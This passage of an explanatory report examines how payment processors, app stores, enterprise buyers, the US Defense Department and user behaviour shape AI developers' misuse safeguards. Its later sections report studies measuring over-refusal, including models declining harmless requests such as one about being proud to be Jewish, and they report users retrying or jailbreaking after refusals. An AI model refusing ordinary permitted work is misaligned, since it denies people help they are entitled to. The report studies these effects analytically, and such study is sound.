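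In the same week, Civitai went further and banned all models and images of real people, however innocent. The ban covered film stars in costume as well as private individuals. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", though it also cites new laws on intimate imagery. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* names 404 Media's own reporting as another pressure. The processors' role is still fairly clear, because Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to prepare for their service.

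Without cards, Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, bank transfers and gift cards. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a loss that would worry most developers. Some buyers may have left because of the bans rather than because they couldn't pay, and others had stocked up in May, when Civitai urged them to buy annual memberships and bulk packs before the cut-off.

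In October Civitai split its business. It turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, into a separate site without adult material that takes cards through the processor Stripe. The main site kept its pornography and went without ordinary card payments. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits the Stripe deal to the company's improved moderation, which it calls a "competitive advantage, not just a cost center". A simpler explanation is that Stripe Accepted Civitai Green because it has no pornography. But a new classification system did help the company respond faster to processors' requirements. When they required new categories of forbidden content in April, Civitai could add them within hours, where the old system would have taken weeks.

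Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The payment processors demanded that Civitai remove all adult material, most of which was probably lawful. Civitai removed only the models that could be used against real people, to keep a chance of taking card payments. It accepted losing half its buyers rather than remove all pornography.

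### Where the banned material went

Civitai told its users that they would have a short time to retrieve their models before it removed them. The models were open-weight, so anyone who had downloaded one could upload it elsewhere. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord to copy them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI tools.

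The ban still made the abuse less convenient. Users could pick a model and generate pictures on Civitai itself, whereas someone who downloads a model needs a computer and software that can run it. The extra work probably discourages casual users more than determined ones.

App-store rules are easier to avoid because a developer can sell the same product on its website. Apple itself tells developers whose apps don't fit that "there is always the open Internet". Grok's website was still producing and hosting sexualised images after the app had passed Apple's review. Business customers usually connect to a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and no app store reviews those requests. In the European Union, Japan and some other markets, developers can also offer iPhone apps outside the App Store. Apple still checks these apps, but the April 2026 version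 of its guidelines exempted them from the bans on offensive and pornographic content.

Card network rules apply to sales on the web. They don't cover payments by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, or models that people can download for free.

### Lawful content that the rules remove

Sex workers and their allies have complained for years that payment companies punish lawful business. *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sent to the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Mastercard's 2021 policy substantially harms sex workers with no demonstrable benefit. A representative of the adult industry told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in one survey said Stripe had banned them. He found it galling that Stripe also earned money from AI platforms that exploited those workers' images. 404 Media's *Credit Card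 Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* extends the complaint to Itch.io, a site for independent games.

Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. It said it allows all lawful purchases and asks merchants only for controls to prevent unlawful ones.

Both sides could be right, because the network sets the rule and other companies apply it. A processor that drops a lawful site loses a few percent of that site's sales. If it keeps a site that turns out to sell illegal images, it risks fines and its own standing with the banks. It will therefore drop doubtful sites even when most of them are probably lawful, much as an overcautious developer sets a classifier's threshold too low. Civitai said processors objected to its adult material "even when it's legal and moderated". That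 description is too favorable, since the site had hosted thousands of AI models for generating images of real people, but the processors' demand also covered drawings of imaginary people.

The complaint matters for misuse safeguards because a gatekeeper loses little from the false positives it causes. An AI developer that blocks a harmless request risks losing a customer, but when a processor makes a site remove harmless pictures, the site and its users bear nearly all of the loss.

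### Advertisers

A single advertiser has less power than Apple or Visa because a developer can usually find another advertiser. Advertisers matter when many leave together, which may partly explain why X's advertising sales fell in the quarter of the Grok scandal.

Advertisers mainly want to keep their brands away from disgusting content. This gives the owner of a social network a reason to remove disgusting posts, because thousands of people might see an advertisement beside one. In a private chat with a chatbot, only one user sees the advertisement, and the developer can leave advertisements out of conversations about sex or violence. This protects the brand whether or not the chatbot answers the user's question. Advertisers could still object to a chatbot's general reputation, as they might have done with Grok, but only after a scandal. They also have less influence over developers that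 earn most of their money from subscriptions and API sales.

### Weapons and pathogens

The only mention of weapons in Apple's safety rules is a ban on depictions that encourage the "illegal or reckless use of weapons and dangerous objects" and on apps that help people buy guns or ammunition. The rules do not mention pathogens, and epidemics come up only in a ban on apps that try to profit from recent disasters. Apple may also reject an app that "risks physical harm". That is broad enough to cover a chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, but Apple's examples are things like inaccurate medical apps, drug-dosage calculators and reckless driving.

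Google's examples of forbidden AI output include malicious code and encouragement of dangerous activities, but not weapons or pathogens. The list is not exhaustive, and AI apps must also follow Google's other Play policies. Visa's riskiest tier includes adult content, dating, gambling and pharmacies, according to LegitScript's *Visa Integrity Risk Program*. Nuvei's *Visa Integrity Risk Program* lists sales of synthetic drugs and similar chemicals among common violations of Mastercard's rules. That list is not exhaustive either, and it covers goods for sale, not information that a chatbot gives away.

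Apple's threat to xAI and the processors' pressure on Civitai and Tensor.Art both concerned sexual images. The closest thing to a weapons rule in these cases was Civitai's ban on pictures of firearms pointed at people. That ban only restricts what a picture may show, so it would not stop a model from explaining how to build a gun.

App stores, card networks and advertisers would find it hard to police dangerous knowledge even if they wanted to. A card network can see that a site sells pornography, but a chatbot subscription looks the same on a bank statement whether the customer asks about recipes or anthrax. An Apple reviewer can upload a photo to Grok and see at once whether the app undresses the person in it. But the reviewer might not think to ask about a virus, and would need a virologist's expertise to judge whether the answer gives real help to a terrorist.

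## What business and government customers require

A bank or a government agency negotiates with an AI developer before it pays, so it can ask for safeguards that app stores don't require. It can send a list of security questions, insist on a certificate or write conditions into the contract. A single contract may be worth more than thousands of subscriptions, which gives developers a strong reason to comply. But large customers mostly ask for protection against harm to themselves, and some have used their bargaining power to make a developer loosen a safeguard.

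### How a safeguard becomes a condition of sale

Large companies commonly send new software suppliers a security questionnaire. They ask, for example, who will be able to see their data and how the supplier tests its systems. A certificate saves both sides some of this work, because the supplier pays an independent auditor once and can show the result to every buyer.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A certified company must assign responsibilities and assess risks, including effects on individuals and society. The standard does not list requests that a model must refuse, so two certified companies can have very different filters.

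AIUC-1 is more specific. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched this standard in 2025 for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it is meant to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a common audit of how suppliers protect customers' data. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, called controls, in six domains. The table draws on a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and on Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a compliance template for the last domain. The right-hand column is a judgement about who would usually suffer if the control failed, and is not part of the standard.

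| AIUC-1 domain | Harms it covers | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks, exposed intellectual property, training on data without permission | The buyer and people in its records |
| Security | Jailbreaks and instructions hidden in material that the agent reads | The buyer |
| Safety | Harmful output | The buyer's users and its reputation |
| Reliability | Invented answers and unauthorised actions | The buyer and its customers |
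| Accountability | Failures that nobody planned for or is responsible for | The buyer |
| Society | Cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, including biological and chemical weapons | Strangers |

Developers also pass rules down through contracts. A cloud provider or software company that resells a model has to accept the developer's usage policy for its own service. The US Defense Department, for instance, used Claude through the platforms of companies that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. Such a rule is easy to write but can be hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of holding it to the policy.

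Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, cloud services that rent out AI models, let business customers adjust their content filters. Azure's basic categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Bedrock's also include insults and misconduct, such as help with fraud, and customers can ban topics they choose or mask personal information. A publisher of crime novels might allow more violence than a maker of homework software. This flexibility suits buyers, who know what would embarrass them, but it doesn't protect people harmed by another customer's settings.

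### Whom the requirements protect

Anthropic's marketing to businesses reflects what it thinks they will pay for. The company's *Safety and Security info sheet* presents resistance to jailbreaks as a way of "ensuring the integrity of AI systems in enterprise environments". The same resistance makes it harder for a terrorist to get help with a nerve agent, but a bank is more immediately worried that someone might talk its customer-service chatbot into revealing account details, or into abusing a customer who then posts a screenshot.

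When a developer builds jailbreak resistance into a model that everybody uses, people other than the buyer also benefit. But a buyer can often protect itself more cheaply. A bank, for example, could restrict its chatbot to questions about banking. This would remove most of the bank's own risk but would not stop a criminal who opens an account directly with the developer.

The government's security checks also mainly protect the buyer's own secrets and systems. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and Claude passed the strictest federal reviews for handling unclassified data in the cloud.

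AIUC-1 is the best evidence on the other side. A buyer who insists on the certificate also gets controls against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, even if it doesn't care about them. But these controls are a small part of the standard, and Aguardic's template for the society domain has just two. They also cost little to satisfy in a product that handles refunds, where few users will ask about pathogens. And the certificate becomes a condition of sale only if enough buyers insist on it. BSI, the British standards body that audits companies for the certificate, promotes it in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as proof that agents are ready for "real-world enterprise deployment".

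Banks have a selfish reason to want safeguards on other people's accounts too, because criminals use AI to attack banks. No single bank would gain much by paying a developer to monitor those accounts, since its competitors would benefit just as much. An industry group can avoid this problem by negotiating for all the banks. The group would have less reason to pay for protection against an epidemic, which would harm banks along with everybody else.

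Most of this evidence comes from vendors and shows what they think buyers want. It supports the view that buyers mainly protect themselves, but it can't show how much they would pay to protect other people.

### Customers who objected to data retention

Businesses also resist some safeguards. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping every user's prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company needs these records to detect misuse spread over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic added that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

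*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that some evaluators still withheld their proprietary test prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over private questions. The questions need to stay secret because a model that has seen them may remember the answers. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could run the tests without exposing the questions.

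Banks, law firms and drug companies had legal reasons to object. They may have to notify clients and rewrite contracts before another company can hold their data. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and an Anthropic employee reviewing a suspicious conversation might not be allowed to.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a cross-section of the market. Competition may have helped the customers' case, since The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a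 month earlier.

Under the new system, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for stolen credentials and for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation. Anthropic does not charge for this, although the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

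The customers therefore accepted monitoring but wanted to control the records and the human review. This suggests that businesses do not simply dislike misuse safeguards. It is also consistent with businesses wanting to protect themselves, since a bank wants to know when a thief is using its account. But the bank has less reason to act on a warning when the suspect is its own employee and the likely victims are outsiders. Anthropic may also find it harder to connect activity across companies when each keeps its own records and reviews its own warnings.

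The interim arrangement was a larger concession. The system was due to reach customers later in the autumn, and until then Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that "Effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Large, well-known companies are probably less likely than anonymous subscribers to plan an attack, so the added risk may have been small. Even so, Anthropic temporarily gave up a safeguard it considered necessary, because important customers found the product difficult to use with it.

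### The Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses"

Government agencies have also run into ordinary refusals. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work. Both sides wanted the same outcome, and the court record shows no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

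The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to restrictions that Anthropic had imposed on purpose. The main account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already gave the department more freedom than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But its policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a human decision.

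That autumn the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

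Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be fatal. He also thought the word "lawful" gave Americans too little protection from surveillance, because legislators had written the existing laws before AI made so much surveillance possible. The company also objected on principle, telling the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

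The department replied that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a weapon within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, the two prohibitions would hardly have limited what the department wanted to do, but it could still reasonably object to letting a company decide borderline cases.

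The department's most practical concern was that Claude might fail it during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders proposing that officials call the company in real time to request an exception, but no commander would want to wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports that Anthropic filed in court, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

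On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its representatives that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

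### The penalty and the courts

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The department found another supplier within hours, when OpenAI announced its own deal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though his description is hardly neutral, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

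In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One law allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under that law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had no sound basis for fearing sabotage. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government had largely abandoned its argument about hidden access.

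The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act is broader, because it covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

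Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The department can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

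Katsas's reasoning could affect safeguards that nobody in this dispute objected to. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, including requests about biological weapons, and this is also manipulation by his definition. Anthropic argues in its petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", though Anthropic has an interest in making the ruling sound sweeping. Katsas was also writing about a department that feared losing functions it considered necessary and authorised by contract, which would seldom be true of help with a pathogen. But a biodefense laboratory could legitimately need such help, and a developer that wanted its business would have to consider the ruling.

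### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Defense Department's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the penalties put far more revenue at risk. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though it had a reason to choose a high figure because it was asking a court for protection. Judge Lin's temporary order in March prevented much of the damage.

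The lesson for other developers depends on which explanation of the penalty they believe. If Judge Lin was right, a company that refused quietly might have lost the contract and little else. The department says it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public. If so, the restrictions themselves led to the penalty. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the department will not have to buy Claude, because both sides agree that the department may choose its own suppliers.

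A developer that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the department's terms. The people whom a surveillance program or an autonomous weapon might harm were not Anthropic's customers, and most would have had no practical way to penalize the company. Anthropic may have hoped that refusing would impress other buyers or help it keep employees who might otherwise have left over autonomous weapons. But it kept the two prohibitions after Hegseth had told it the consequences, and the simplest explanation is that it believed the prohibitions were right.

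## What refusals cost in users and sales

A subscriber who dislikes a refusal can close the conversation and try another chatbot, but can't demand new contract terms the way the Defense Department did. Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests and how people react, but they know much less about how many of those people stop paying.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

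The usual test of over-refusal sends a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counts how many it declines. XSTest, an early example from 2023, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, such as questions about how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a person. OR-Bench, from 2024, collects borderline prompts that resemble dangerous instructions but are harmless.

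Measuring refusals requires deciding what counts as one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) searches replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals in unusual wording. A classifier that looks for harmful text would do worse, because refusals contain nothing harmful and would be labeled safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The models mostly agreed about refusals of harmless prompts, but much less about which answers were harmful.

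Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Models that refused more were not reliably safer. Airavata-7B, the strictest, still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Across all the models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A developer whose model refuses too many harmless prompts may therefore be able to please its customers without helping criminals, by training the model to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. But the study compared different models, and a developer that only moves the threshold on one filter still trades one error for the other.

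These percentages also differ from the refusal rates customers encounter. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 4.22% of those in XSTest and 2.80% in BOLD, a set of prompts about people that was not designed to provoke refusals. The few refusals that occur can be insulting. The same model declined to respond to someone who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory.

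Developers have since made considerable progress on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models through ten public test suites and found that they now refuse few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal suites. Over-refusal remains a problem elsewhere. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.40%. Tests full of everyday phrases are also a poor guide to filters for specialist subjects, so a model can pass them and still frustrate biologists, as Claude Fable 5 did.

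### Using chance to measure who leaves

A refusal does a developer little commercial harm if the user simply rephrases the question. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to measure how often users leave instead. Directly comparing users who were refused with users who were answered is misleading, because models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an older open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but adjusting for the prompts reduced that gap to about three points.

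A developer could measure more reliably how refusals affect its user numbers and sales by having its model answer a random sample of the requests it is supposed to refuse, but that would mean deliberately helping with requests the developer considers dangerous. Companies that build products on somebody else's model usually can't run this experiment because they don't control what the model refuses.

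Kireyev's solution relies on language models generating text partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused in one conversation and answered in the next. One request, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog, appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once. Since the wording was identical, the difference was probably due to chance, much as if an experimenter had assigned the refusals at random.

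Most prompts don't have an exact twin, so the full method also uses near-duplicates and statistical prediction:

1. An AI judge labels whether the model's first reply was a refusal.
2. Software converts each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and a moderation tool adds a score for how risky it is. Kireyev drops prompts with a score of almost zero, since models seldom refuse them.
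3. The log shows whether the user sent another message after the first reply.
4. Statistical models predict, for each prompt, how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue after an answer.

The effect of a refusal is then, before a correction,

average over refused conversations of (1 if the user continued, 0 if not) − (predicted chance of continuing after an answer).

In one of the nine *Encanto* refusals, the user left but had a 29.3% predicted chance of writing again after an answer, so that conversation contributes −0.293. The correction uses answered conversations that closely resemble the refused ones. If users in those conversations continued less often than predicted, the estimated loss shrinks. For this version of GPT-4 Turbo, the result was −13.4 points, meaning that about 13 of every 100 users it refused left but would have written again after an answer.

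### What the logs show

The logs come from two free research services. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a 2023 public demonstration site that offered many models, and WildChat contains conversations with a chatbot that gave free access to OpenAI's models. Kireyev took two samples from WildChat, one of general traffic and one with a higher share of risky prompts. The analysis covers 19 pairs of model and dataset, with four models appearing in two samples. Thirteen pairs had enough data for an estimate that Kireyev considers precise.

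| Model | Dataset | Change in users who continue (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
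| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without safety training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

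The first seven rows show losses of 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six show no clear effect, though a loss is still possible for some of them. GPT-4.1-mini's interval rules out a loss of even one point, while GPT-4o-mini's interval on risky prompts includes a loss of 11. Some of the estimates described as precise are not very precise, because Kireyev selected the 13 pairs before accounting for the fact that many conversations came from the same people. Accounting for this widened the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo to 28 points.

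The six excluded pairs include Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts and so left too few answers to compare. The method works worst on the strictest models, whose developers may have the most to learn from it.

The loss per refusal fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points across three successive versions of GPT-4. OpenAI may have learned to refuse more tactfully, or the users may have changed, since the logs for each version cover different months. Chance could also explain the decline, because the three intervals overlap heavily. The overall loss also depends on how often each version refused. The March 2023 version refused 4.1% of the risky prompts in its sample, the November version 16.3% and the January version 9.3%. Multiplying each rate by the loss per refusal gives about 7, 22 and 9 users lost per thousand risky conversations, so the November version lost about three times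 as many as the March version despite its smaller loss per refusal.

The same version of GPT-4o, on the same site in overlapping months, lost 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic but only 2.9 in the sample with extra risky prompts. The general figure also counts only prompts with some sign of risk, and their typical risk score was slightly higher than in the other sample. Kireyev concludes that the size of the loss depends partly on who is asking, so a developer can't determine its own loss from someone else's data. That is plausible, though the intervals for these two estimates also overlap.

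Most users who stayed after a refusal kept trying to get what they had asked for. An AI judge classified their next messages and found that 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request and another 20% tried a jailbreak or other pressure. This helps explain the odd result for GPT-3.5-turbo, where refusals seemed to keep people talking. In that sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, as users pressed send again to get another response and often got the content they wanted.

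### Limits of the conversation logs

Both services attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to ordinary consumers. Most of the models are old, and the newest logs date from July 2025. The labels cover refusals for lack of ability as well as for safety, although restricting the data to risky prompts should make safety refusals more common.

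The figures also don't separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. Some of the people who left had wanted help with something harmful, and a developer that built its filter to stop them would count their departure as a success. People with harmless requests might react more strongly to a refusal because they did nothing to deserve it, or less strongly because they can rephrase honestly.

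Refused and answered prompts could also differ in ways that the 1,024 numbers fail to capture, such as a jailbreak phrase. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 pairs, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the results, which is reassuring for those six. When a second AI judge labelled the refusals independently, the losses for the three GPT-4 versions were smaller, but the downward trend was the same.

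The largest gap in this evidence is between ending a conversation and giving up an account. Someone who leaves after a refusal may return within an hour, and no user of either service had a subscription to cancel.

### How people judge a refusal beside an answer

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals on Chatbot Arena, a site where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to identify refusals, then applied it to almost 50,000 votes. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for lack of ability 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. These figures are low partly because many votes end in a tie. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

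Both models in a vote receive the same prompt, so risky prompts can't explain that 4%, though they could explain the early departures in the logs. But the refusing model may have been weaker in other ways, and a side-by-side vote makes a refusal look worse than it would to a subscriber using one chatbot, who doesn't see what a competitor would have written. Pasch's result is closer to what a developer would face if its customers routinely tried two products. The penalty was milder when the prompt was plainly sensitive, such as one about illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the user's request.

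Wording was the main subject of Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people requests with an assigned motive, either innocent or malicious. One participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and another might want the same jokes to turn into insults. Each participant then rated replies of several kinds:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
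- an offer of help with a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail
- a full answer.

Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But Zheng and colleagues found that the nine leading models they examined rarely used it.

This may not mean that a developer can keep its safeguards and lose few customers by being vague. The replies in this category were deliberately incomplete, with nothing to indicate this. Participants judged answers to questions that somebody else had chosen, and none of their own work depended on the missing detail. A chemist who needs an exact figure would soon notice it was missing and might resent the pretence more than an honest refusal.

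The same participants preferred a full answer whatever motive they were assigned. Motive made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations. The participants were only role-playing, but the result suggests that satisfaction scores would be about as high when a model helps a malicious user as when it helps an innocent one.

Explaining refusals may help less when they are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants were also more satisfied with wrong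 answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

The system attributed these refusals to missing or conflicting information, not safety, and the questions were harmless ones about subjects such as health and law. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when a refusal implies that they are planning harm. In Pasch's voting data, ethical refusals won half as often as refusals for lack of ability, which suggests that people would react worse. A developer with a strict filter should not count on polite explanations to keep its customers.

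### How votes can change what a model refuses

Customers' dislike of refusals can change a model's behavior before anyone cancels a subscription. Developers ask people to choose the better of two replies and use these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then train the main model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people nearly always vote against refusals, the reward model learns to give refusals low scores, and the main model learns to refuse less without anyone at the company deciding to weaken a safeguard.

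Leaderboards add a public version of the same pressure, because developers advertise their positions on them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that interrupts people's normal chats from time to time to show them a second reply from a randomly chosen competitor. It turns their votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that

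chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

Scale AI adjusts its model ranking for length, formatting and loading time, so a model can't climb just by writing longer replies. Unless a leaderboard also adjusts for refusals, each vote a model loses because it refused lowers its rating.

The more often a model refuses, the more its leaderboard rating suffers. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 2% of prompts and wins only 4% of the votes on those prompts, as in Pasch's data. Ignoring ties, it wins 49.1% of all votes, which puts it about six points behind on the scale used for chess ratings. If it refuses 10% of prompts, it falls about 32 points behind. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in 2,000 would therefore have almost no effect on a model's rating, but one that wrongly blocks far more could cost the model several places where the leading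 models are close together.

Developers also can't tell from votes which refusals were mistakes. Pasch's voters penalised refusals less when the prompt was clearly sensitive, but they still penalised them. If a company trained only on such votes, its model would gradually lose justified refusals along with mistaken ones.

Developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human voters to judge responses. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people do, but show no such leniency toward refusals for lack of ability. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that six reward models undervalued partial compliance and often favoured the more direct refusals that people disliked. A developer that relies on AI judges may therefore keep too many refusals and learn that customers are annoyed only when they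 complain or leave.

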